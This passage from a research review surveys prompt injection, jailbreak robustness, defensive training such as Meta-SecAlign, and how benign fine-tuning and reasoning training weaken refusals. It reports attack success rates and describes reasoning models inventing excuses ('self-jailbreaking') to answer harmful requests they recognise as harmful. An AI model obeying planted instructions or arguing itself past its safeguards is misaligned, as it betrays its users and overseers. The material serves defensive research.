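The two methods also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, by similar amounts. The manipulation here was a user saying they favored a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. Before any training, the researchers copied a small Gemma model's activations from the plain question into the version with the user's opinion. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the suggestion from 49 to 86 percent.

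Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already has. In the earlier example of models A and B, perfect consistency would lower A's jailbreak rate from 40 to 5 percent, but B's only from 45 to 35 percent. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing requests that the model already refused when they were worded plainly. Planted instructions are often harmless in themselves, so teaching a model to resist them takes different training.

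### Training on a benchmark's requests

If safety tuning mainly covers requests like those in its data, a model trained on a public benchmark might look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues tested this with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers often use to compare jailbreaks. They fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench, then attacked them with 13 jailbreak methods, using both the HarmBench requests and new ones chosen to be different.

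| Models | Average attack success, HarmBench | Average attack success, new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, original | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Older models, trained on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The training lowered attack success by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on requests the models hadn't seen, so they hadn't simply memorised which requests to refuse.

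The size of this benefit is uncertain, though. For all 13 attacks, the published results for the trained Qwen model on new requests are identical to those for the trained Mistral model on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. The other results show attack success falling by about 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 points for Mistral on the new requests. The trained models may also have become more reluctant to answer harmless requests, which the experiment didn't measure.

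Xu and colleagues conclude that the newer models are more robust mainly because of better safety training, not exposure to the benchmark. Their advantage over the original older models was almost as large on new requests (36.0 points) as on HarmBench (40.2), so memorising requests can't explain most of it. But training on HarmBench reproduced about 70 percent of the advantage on both sets. If the newer models' developers had used HarmBench in training, that could also have improved the models' results on new requests, and this comparison wouldn't show it.

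The two newer models are also commercial products with additional safeguards, and Qwen2.5 came out after HarmBench, so it may have trained on some of the benchmark's requests. Not all newer models were more robust. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which also came out after HarmBench, had average attack success rates of about 62 percent on it, slightly higher than those of the original older models.

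## Instruction training and obedience to planted instructions

Safety tuning does little to stop a model from following a planted instruction as harmless as "approve this CV". To resist it, the model has to treat the CV as material to read, whatever instructions it contains. A common hypothesis is that instruction training makes this harder, because a model that learns to follow its user's instructions also learns to follow any others it comes across.

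In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) attributed prompt injection both to instruction training, which teaches models to follow instructions anywhere in their input, and to the lack of a boundary between instructions and outside text. If so, a base model, which has had no instruction training, should be hard to hijack. The team therefore fine-tuned base models to do one fixed task each, using only inputs and correct outputs. The best attacks succeeded against these models less than 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent against OpenAI's instruction-trained GPT-3.5-Turbo.

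A later test was less favourable. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that attacks succeeded four to ten times less often on models trained this way than on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but still worked on some of those models. The models that did their task best also tended to be the easiest to hijack.

Neither experiment isolates instruction training. GPT-3.5-Turbo differs from the other models in many ways, and a model fine-tuned on only one task may ignore everything else, regardless of which model it was fine-tuned from. A fairer test compares a base model with the post-trained version of the same model.

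### Before and after post-training

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B. They told each model it was a customer-service agent for an invented company and should discuss only the company's products. They sent it 300 messages meant to make it do something else. The base model complied with 65 percent of them and the post-trained model with 28 percent.

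The drop is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that learning to follow instructions made the model more resistant. Post-training changes many things at once, and other parts of it, such as safety tuning, could have outweighed any harm from instruction training.

The injections were also in the user's own message, so the test measures whether a model follows its developer's rules when a user challenges them. Ignoring an instruction in a document is a different skill, which Wen and colleagues tested only in the post-trained model. It obeyed 25 percent of 600 instructions planted in simulated search results, but 73 percent of a separate set of 60 that looked like support tickets. Without results for the base model, we can't tell whether post-training raised or lowered these rates.

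The team also examined the activations of both versions with a linear probe, one of the simple classifiers described earlier. If h is the list of activations at some point in the network, the probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned from labelled examples. Here, a high score meant that the prompt contained an injection. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random ordinary query, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. It was 1.00 for both versions at the first of the network's 36 layers.

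The base model's activations already separated injections from ordinary queries, so post-training didn't create that difference. But a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't understand that a message is an attack. The first layer does little more than encode the words, many of the attacks used telltale phrases, and there were only 60 ordinary queries. When the researchers used harmless queries with vocabulary similar to the attacks, the post-trained model's first-layer score fell to 0.888. A first-layer classifier also caught only 13 percent of attacks that replaced some letters with digits, while one at layer 24 caught them all. The researchers didn't run these harder tests on the base model.

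Detecting an injection is also different from predicting whether the model will obey it. With another model, Mistral-7B, working as an agent, a probe perfectly separated poisoned tool outputs from clean ones. A probe predicting whether the model would obey scored 0.72 on one set of tasks and 0.54, barely better than guessing, on the other.

Wen and colleagues tested which parts of the post-trained Qwen model determine whether it obeys a planted instruction. They took cases where the model obeyed and replaced its activations with the average from cases where it resisted. Replacing activations in the first half of the network changed little, but replacing them at layer 24 stopped about 90 percent of the attacks. The same replacement stopped only about 12 percent of more varied attacks from public collections. Post-training had also increased the difference between the resisting and obeying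 activations late in the network, so it may have changed how the model uses information it already had.

### Instructions in code comments

The drop after post-training was much smaller in an experiment on code. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, gave ten open models 700 unfinished web applications each. A comment in each application described the missing code in a way that would create a security hole. Automated detectors then checked whether the finished code had a weakness of at least medium severity. The ten models included three pairs of base and instruction-trained versions:

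| Model | Insecure code from the base version | Insecure code from the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro 3B | 92.3% | 84.1% |

The base version did at least as badly in every pair, although the DeepSeek gap is small enough to be due to chance. Munir and colleagues conclude that instruction training isn't necessary for this behaviour, which is already present after pretraining.

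This makes sense because public code is full of comments followed by code that does what they describe, so a model can learn to follow comments just by learning to predict the next token. The results therefore count against the strong form of the hypothesis, that a model never trained to follow instructions won't follow an injected one. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives this as the idea behind Jatmo.

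These results are weaker evidence about prompt injection in general. The user asked the models to complete the parts marked by the comments, so a model that obeyed a comment was also obeying its user. A well-trained assistant might notice the security hole, but it had no competing instruction to follow. The base and tuned versions also received prompts in different formats, which could have hidden or exaggerated a small difference between them.

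### Why larger models can do worse

Some planted instructions aren't attacks. If a user asks a model to translate meeting notes that include the remark "put this in a table", the model should translate the remark, not make a table. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark of such cases. Each text contains three stray instructions, and a model passes only if it does the user's task, ignores all three and keeps to the right format.

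Larger models in the Qwen3 family often did worse. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0 percent for the 600-million-parameter model to 37.6 percent for the 235-billion-parameter model. Reasoning lowered the scores of the ordinary models up to 32 billion parameters but raised those of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

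One possible reason is that small models are less able to act on a stray instruction. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested planted instructions that conflicted with the requested task. Qwen3 models dropped the task to follow the planted instruction 26 percent of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 74 percent at 4 billion and 95 percent at 32 billion. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the planted instruction.

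Su and colleagues suggest that the wrong response is also more natural for larger models. For the smallest model, responses that followed the stray instructions had 2.24 times the perplexity of correct responses, compared with only 1.30 times for the 32-billion-parameter model. This fits their explanation, but the wrong responses all came from the largest Qwen3 model, so they may have been more predictable to the larger models in that family simply because those models write in a similar way.

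These findings are compatible with the ones about base models. Wen and Munir and their colleagues compared the same model before and after post-training, while DistractionIF compares finished chat models of different sizes and includes no base models from the Qwen3 family. Post-training could make every model less obedient to planted instructions than its base version, with larger finished models still more obedient than smaller ones.

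Some evidence supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, that getting better at following instructions makes a model more likely to obey planted ones. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) compared three Llama chat models without special defences. The model that followed instructions best was the most vulnerable on every benchmark. It was the same size as the second-best at following instructions, so size alone can't explain the result. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers could only assume that the models' post-training was similar.

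The wording of a planted instruction also affects compliance. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that adding an explicit demand to ignore earlier instructions lowered compliance from 32.0 to 23.9 percent in Claude Opus and from 11.8 to 6.1 percent in GPT-5.2, perhaps because their training covered such attacks. In Claude Sonnet, it raised compliance from 43.7 to 59.6 percent. A model that resists obvious attacks may therefore still follow a less conspicuous instruction in a document.

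Su and colleagues also showed that further training can help. They used reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples to reward Qwen3-8B for doing the user's task and ignoring stray instructions. Its pass rate rose from 54 to 66 percent when the task instruction and the text were in one message, and from 60 to 75.5 percent when the task instruction was in the system prompt, where developers set a model's role and rules. Its scores on ordinary instruction-following tests also rose slightly.

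### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Defensive training needs a way to tell the model which text to obey. *StruQ* introduced separate channels for instructions and data. The system marks the boundary with reserved tokens and removes those tokens from outside text so an attacker can't forge the boundary (AIhub, 2025). The model then trains on simulated injections to learn what the boundary means.

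Meta-SecAlign builds on a successor called SecAlign, whose training examples are simple to make. In one, the user asks for a recipe, and the data is the word "omelette" followed by a planted question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. Chen and colleagues get both answers from the original model by giving it the recipe request without the injection, then the yoga question alone, so the model doesn't need to resist injections to produce good training data.

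They then use direct preference optimisation, the preference-tuning method described earlier, to minimise

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P_good / P₀_good) − ln(P_bad / P₀_bad)]).

P is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, sets how strongly changes from P₀ to P affect the loss. Before training, P equals P₀ for both answers, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the recipe ten times as probable and the yoga answer a tenth as probable, the loss falls to about 0.49.

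### Learning to ignore whatever comes last

The original SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so a model could do well in training just by ignoring the last instruction, without learning to distinguish instructions from data.

The shortcut failed when Llama 3.3 70B worked as an agent. The system prompt already contained instructions, and the user's real request came last. In one example, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's letter and adjust a rent payment. The model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty reply.

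Chen and colleagues tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. It completed only 15.5 percent of the tasks when all the training injections came at the end, but 84.5 percent when about half came at the beginning. Attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time on the first version and 1.9 percent on the second, so the first would look better if judged by attack success alone.

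Varying the position of the injections wasn't enough by itself. When the training answers came from an older OpenAI model, the agent again completed only 15.5 percent of the tasks. With answers from GPT-5, it completed 57.7 percent but resisted injections less well. Chen and colleagues argue that training on answers in another model's style changes the model in ways unrelated to security.

Two further tests suggest that the new version learned more than another shortcut based on position. The team hid two to ten injections inside news articles, though training had placed them only at the beginning and end. Attacks succeeded 0.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent for the original model. The team also asked the model to rephrase commands without carrying them out. It did this correctly 78.9 percent of the time, up from 19.8 percent, so it had not simply learned to skip anything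 that looked like an instruction.

### How much protection this gives

The training used only simple injections and no agent tasks, but the protection carried over to both agents and web browsing. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Original model | After Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Varied instructions planted in text (SEP) | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| One fixed instruction planted in text (AlpacaFarm) | 95.7% | 0.5% |
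| Harmful use of tools (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful use of tools in longer tasks (AgentDojo) | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Attacks completed while browsing the web (WASP) | 2.4% | 0% |
| AlpacaFarm with text optimised by GCG | 98.1% | 47.1% |

The model's usefulness fell by at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks it completed rose from 59.8 to 84.5 percent, apparently because the training also fixed unrelated faults in how this model called tools. Three other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, completed slightly fewer tasks after the training.

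The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that GCG still succeeded almost half the time, and attackers can use it on any model they can download. The defence also depends on the surrounding software labelling outside text correctly. If a user pastes a poisoned document into an ordinary message, no label marks the document as untrusted.

How often planted instructions succeed against commercial models depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on AgentDojo but 52.6 percent on SEP. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3 and 74.6 percent. AgentDojo attacks try to trigger harmful actions, while SEP plants ordinary instructions, so a company could prevent the more dangerous failures and still leave its model likely to follow ordinary planted instructions. Filters around these products may also explain some of the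 low rates.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of injections can learn to resist those but remain vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI addresses this by also training an attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes injections, tries them on a group of defending models and revises them. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when an injection works, and rewards the defenders for resisting and for completing their original task, so a defender can't succeed by returning an empty reply.

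OpenAI has used increasingly strong versions of this attacker to train each production model since GPT-5.2, and credits the method for making GPT-5.6 Sol its most resistant model at the time. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as OpenAI's leading model from four months earlier.

This links a change in a widely used model to a particular kind of training, but it isn't a controlled comparison. A sixfold reduction could also mean a fall from 60 to 10 percent or from 0.6 to 0.1 percent, and the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their email. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

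## How further training on harmless data weakens refusal

A company that trains a safety-tuned model on its own customer-service conversations usually wants to change the model's knowledge or writing style. But the training can also make the model answer harmful requests, even if every conversation is harmless. An attacker may then be able to get harmful answers by asking plainly, without a jailbreak.

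Most studies of benign fine-tuning test models with plain harmful requests, so they provide good evidence about lost refusals but only indirect evidence about manipulation. Manipulative prompts appear mainly in research on reasoning models.

### From the first experiments to current models

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models gave harmful answers more often after this training, even though no one was trying to make them unsafe. Lyu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result by training Llama 2 on school mathematics problems.

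The problem persists in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for five passes over as few as 100 Alpaca examples. They compared two methods: training all the weights, and LoRA, a common method that needs less compute and trains a much smaller set of added weights while leaving the originals fixed. The table shows how many plain harmful requests each model answered and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent.

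| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
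| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Training all the weights badly damaged Llama's general abilities. After 5,000 examples it scored little better than guessing, so a developer would probably notice and discard it. The Qwen result after 100 examples is more worrying. That model answered almost nine times as many harmful requests but lost less than five points on MMLU, so it would still look normal in an ordinary capability test.

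### How much results vary between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much figures like these change by chance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on equal numbers of Alpaca and Dolly examples, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the models on 440 plain harmful requests.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more compliant in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73 percent of the requests after four passes through Dolly with one seed and 82 percent with another.

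The gap between the highest and lowest of five runs is on average about 2.3 times their standard deviation. A gap of 9 points therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of

4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points,

even if the two training methods were equally safe. This estimate is pessimistic because it uses the most variable case, but it means that a gap of less than about ten points between single runs is weak evidence. The increases of more than 50 points that Guo and colleagues found after training all the weights are far too large to come from the seed, even though they averaged only two runs. So is the difference between LoRA and full training after 100 examples.

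The measured harm also depends on how researchers test a model. When Fraser and colleagues made replies more random, the Llama models became more harmful on average, while the Mistral models showed no clear change. One Llama model criticized the user for a racist request on one try and complied on another. Counting refusals can exaggerate the harm. When asked for political insults, a fine-tuned Llama model wrote a bland remark about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance.

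Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions, which would have refused fewer requests even before further training. Their results are therefore a better guide to how noisy the measurements are than to how much further training weakens refusal.

### Overwriting the weights behind refusal

The simplest explanation is that new training overwrites the weights that make a model refuse. Each training example has a gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make the example's answer more probable. If a harmless example and a harmful one have gradients g₁ and g₂, their similarity is

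(g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|).

A value near 1 means that the two examples change the weights in nearly the same way, so training on the harmless one would weaken refusal much as training on the harmful one would.

Guo and colleagues tested whether a few examples that conflict with safety cause all the damage. They trained a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. The model still answered 52.7 percent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 percent after training on random examples. When they ranked the examples another way, the model trained on the least conflicting ones answered 66.7 percent. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

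That conclusion depends on the rankings being accurate, which there is reason to doubt. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested scores from the two earlier papers that Guo and colleagues relied on. They trained Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ranked by each score from most to least risky. With one gradient score, the model answered 3.5 percent of plain harmful requests after training on the supposedly riskiest group and 15.6 percent after training on the supposedly safest. So Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples may not have been especially safe.

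Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for overwriting in a different way. They trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the result, which gave them a harmful direction V. During ordinary fine-tuning, they then measured

drift = (current weights − original weights) · V / |V|.

In three models, the drift kept growing during training on harmless data while a separate safety score fell, often unevenly. In Qwen3-8B, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. A model may tolerate some change to its weights before its refusals suddenly fail, so a safety test early in fine-tuning could be falsely reassuring.

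Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the harmful direction using supervised fine-tuning, the same method as the harmless training. They used preference tuning to find a safety direction, along which the model barely moved. The harmful direction may therefore partly reflect supervised fine-tuning itself, so the model's drift along it doesn't prove that harmless data teaches something specifically harmful.

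Their results from choosing training examples are stronger. They scored each example by how much further it pushed the weights in the harmful direction than in the safety direction. After training on the riskiest 1,000 Dolly examples, Qwen3-8B answered 71.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 2.6 percent after training on the safest 1,000. The rates for the three groups in between were 29.5, 10.2 and 7.3 percent. These differences are much larger than the variation between random seeds, so two harmless datasets of the same size can have very different effects on refusal.

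These models were trained with LoRA, so LoRA doesn't reliably prevent the damage. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also worked for choosing data for the 32-billion-parameter version, where the rates ranged from 28.9 to 2.0 percent.

### Similarity to the original safety data

The damage may also depend on how similar the new data is to the data that taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusals learned from a narrow set of examples would be fragile if later training used similar text.

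To control the safety data, they built their own chat versions of Llama 2. Each was trained on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were similar to the later fine-tuning data, dissimilar to it, or randomly chosen. They measured similarity using the activations of a model without safety tuning. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat messages with summaries, and sent it plain harmful requests.

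Models whose safety data was dissimilar to the later training data gave harmful answers less often, by up to 10.33 percentage points. That figure comes from the most favourable comparisons. In the seven-billion-parameter model with 5,000 safety examples and no added defence, the difference was 5.0 points after further training on Alpaca and 3.3 after SAMSum, which is small enough that it could be due to the random seed.

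The evidence that dissimilar safety data does better than similar data is stronger than the evidence for how much better it does. It did better in all 16 comparisons that used Alpaca or SAMSum, across two model sizes and with or without extra defences. Many of these comparisons share a starting model, so they aren't 16 independent tests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

The amount of safety data seems to matter more than its similarity. Without added defences, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 32.3 percent of requests after it was trained on all of the roughly 7,800 safety examples and then on Alpaca. The rate was 39.7 percent when the safety training used only the 5,000 least similar examples. A developer would probably do better to use all the safety data than only the least similar part.

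### Features of the new data

Some kinds of harmless example weaken refusal much more than others. He and colleagues (2024) found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats were especially damaging. After Hsiung and colleagues trained a model on 100 list-style questions from Alpaca, it gave harmful answers to 69.7 percent of requests. That is more than twice the rate after training on 52,000 Alpaca examples, and slightly more than the 64.0 percent after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

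It isn't clear why lists are so damaging. One possibility is that 100 similar examples all push the weights the same way, while the pushes from a varied dataset partly cancel out. Harmful instructions are also often written as numbered steps, so a model that has learned to start lists may more easily start a harmful one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also cite Pandey and colleagues (2025) for the view that particular features of the new content can override safety tuning.

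The damage also depends on how unfamiliar the answers are to the model. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written or borrowed answers with ones Llama wrote. Training the model on its own answers did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version made it slightly safer. Since the training procedure was the same, the damage must come largely from the content or style of the answers.

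This fits the overwriting explanation. Training a model on an answer to which it already assigns high probability hardly changes its weights, while text in an unfamiliar style requires bigger changes, which may also affect refusals.

With speech models, a recording can resemble harmful speech in what the speaker says or in how it sounds. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained three speech models on harmless spoken questions, then tested them with undisguised harmful requests read aloud.

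Before further training, Kimi-Audio answered 4.6 percent of the harmful requests. It answered 87.1 percent after training on the quarter of the harmless questions closest in meaning to harmful ones, and 5.4 percent after training on a random quarter. Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals weakened more after training on recordings that sounded similar to harmful ones than after training on questions similar in meaning. Training on similar-sounding recordings made Audio Flamingo 3 safer. A screening method that works for one model may therefore choose the wrong data for another.

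### Recognising harm without refusing

Fine-tuning might also leave a model able to recognise a harmful request but break the connection between recognising it and refusing. Guo and colleagues favour this explanation. In their view, pretraining teaches a model what is harmful, safety tuning teaches it to refuse what it recognises as harmful, and fine-tuning disturbs only the connection between recognition and refusal.

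The first analysis examined which opening words the model's activations favoured at each layer. After fine-tuning, support for refusal words still grew through the network as it had before, but support for compliant words grew faster and ended up higher. The model apparently still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply now outweighed it.

They then copied the final layer's activations from the safety-tuned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. The model computes its next word directly from those activations, so copying them would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had begun. The result is therefore little evidence of where it began.

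Another measurement concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing it. The sensitivity of one part of the network is

the largest average of (v · gᵢ)² over the requests, for any direction v of length one.

In part of the last layer, this gradient measure rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while a similar measure for science knowledge rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning specifically disrupts the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. But gradients are small when a model is almost certain to refuse and grow as refusal becomes unlikely, so the rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

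The best evidence that a model can still distinguish harmful requests after this training is how quickly refusals return. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful answer rate back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A model probably could not relearn what counts as harmful across many subjects from only ten examples.

Guo and colleagues also started the fine-tuned models' replies with a short apology. In a version of Llama trained with 10,000 extra safety examples, this cut the share of harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. However, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a refusal phrase has a similar effect on a base model with no safety tuning, so this test can't show that the earlier safety tuning survived.

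Roh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about speech models. The evidence is clearer there because the part of the model that turns sound into internal representations stayed fixed during fine-tuning, so it couldn't have lost information about harm. The damage was in the later layers that produce refusals. In text models, by contrast, they say fine-tuning overwrites both recognition of harm and refusal. Guo and colleagues' results count against that contrast, as do results from reasoning models, which still label harmful requests correctly after they stop refusing them.

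### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest that some harmless examples weaken refusal by directly teaching a model to stop refusing. Safety-tuned models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. If a dataset pairs such requests with helpful answers, the model learns to answer them, and it may also start answering requests that really are harmful.

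Suppose the museum chatbot refuses to say where the toilets are because the question resembles one about the treasure hunt. Its owner trains it on several such questions with helpful answers. The chatbot could learn that questions about toilets are fine, or to answer questions about locations in general, including where the prize is.

Wang, Hu and colleagues built sets of harmless examples that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct initially refused at different rates. They found that two conditions had to hold together. The model had to refuse many of the examples at first, and there had to be no superficial feature that let it treat them as a special case. The results were very different when only one condition held:

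| Share of harmless training requests refused at first | Superficial feature available? | Harmful requests answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Yes | 5% |
| 33% | No | 11% |
| 91% | No | 69% |

Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between 5 and 69 percent is much larger than the noise Fraser and colleagues measured. The tests used plain harmful requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

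The team then held the superficial feature constant. They made four versions of the same 100 examples, all with identical answers. Before training, the model refused these versions 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the time. After training, a judge rated the model's replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, so the model became more harmful as the training had to reverse more refusals.

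Training on the original, unmodified examples left the score at 1.00, compared with 1.01 before training. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA here, whereas the 75.4 percent that Guo and colleagues found after 100 Alpaca examples came from training all the weights. Guo and colleagues' own LoRA model answered only 2.4 percent, so the two sets of results don't seem to conflict. Safety offset learning can therefore explain why certain examples are dangerous even with a method as gentle as LoRA, but it can't fully explain the damage from training all the weights on ordinary instructions, most of which a model never refused.

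A content filter flagged none of the examples in the team's main dataset, so a company can't rely on such filters to catch this problem. Irpan and colleagues expected that training on harmless requests that look dangerous would reduce needless refusals, but the same examples could also weaken necessary ones. A developer who uses them should also include harmful requests with refusals, and test the model on both kinds of request afterwards.

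### How reasoning models argue themselves out of refusing

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often create them by training an existing chat model on mathematics, science or programming problems with worked solutions. This training is also benign fine-tuning, but it can weaken refusal in a new way.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared nine open reasoning models, ranging from 600 million to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. Developers had trained the reasoning versions with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The original models helped with fewer than 5 percent of 313 plain harmful requests, while the reasoning versions helped with about 60 to 95 percent.

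The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 percent of the time. This test used only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would also have scored well. But the models' reasoning also supports this conclusion. In more than 85 percent of the cases in which a model reasoned its way into complying, it had first noted that the request was harmful or illegal.

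A museum chatbot trained this way might reason that a visitor wants the answer to the treasure hunt and that it shouldn't reveal the answer. It might then suppose, though the visitor never said so, that the visitor works at the museum and is checking the clues, and give the answer. In an ordinary jailbreak the user has to supply the false excuse, but here the model does, which Yong and Bach call "self-jailbreaking". Other common excuses were that the request was hypothetical, educational or for a story.

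The training data didn't contain these excuses. One of the models, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning problems, and Yong and Bach found none of the most frequent phrases in them. The model seems to have learned to keep working towards an answer and applied this habit to harmful requests too.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses affect the model or just accompany a decision it has already made. They identified one direction in the activations for compliance and another for how harmful the model considers a request. After the model wrote an excuse, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness score fell by 2.9. When they went back to the same point and had the model write a sentence without an excuse, the scores changed by only −0.2 and 0.1. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse often made the model refuse again, so the excuses probably contribute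 to compliance.

Self-jailbreaking doesn't account for all of the compliance. It appeared in 20 to 60 percent of the successful requests, depending on the model. The training may also have weakened refusals in the same ways as other benign fine-tuning. In s1.1, the compliance score was already much higher than in the original model by the end of the request, before the model began reasoning.

The success rates are also high partly because Yong and Bach used a lenient threshold. Their judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and they counted any answer scoring above 1 as a success, even a mostly unhelpful one with one useful detail. A stricter threshold would lower the rates, but probably not enough to eliminate the increase from under 5 percent to at least 60 percent.

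### Restoring refusals with 50 examples

To fix the problem, Yong and Bach added examples of safety reasoning to the original 1,000 training problems and trained the seven-billion-parameter s1.1 model again. Each example shows a model using a written policy to reason about a harmful request and then refusing. With only 50 such examples, the new model refused more than 95 percent of plain harmful requests and did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. Those tests don't measure whether it also refused more harmless requests.

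Excuses still appeared in about 37 percent of the repaired model's reasoning that ended in a safe answer, but the model no longer acted on them. This suggests that the examples mainly strengthened its tendency to refuse, without changing how it reasons.

Yong and Bach also used manipulative prompts, which makes this one of the few experiments on benign fine-tuning to test both kinds:

| Requests | Success against s1.1 7B | Success after adding safety reasoning |
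|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| The same requests, reworded | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| The same requests, with the start of the reply supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| Jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset | 90.7% | 19.7% |

Jailbreaks added little against the unrepaired model because it already complied with most plain requests. Against the repaired model, disguising the same requests roughly tripled their success rate. The repair made the model much safer overall, but protected it less against manipulation than the results for plain requests suggest. Using all 1,000 available safety examples gave similar results on WildJailbreak, so the model probably needs examples of disguised requests, not just more plain ones.

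### Whether reasoning makes models safer

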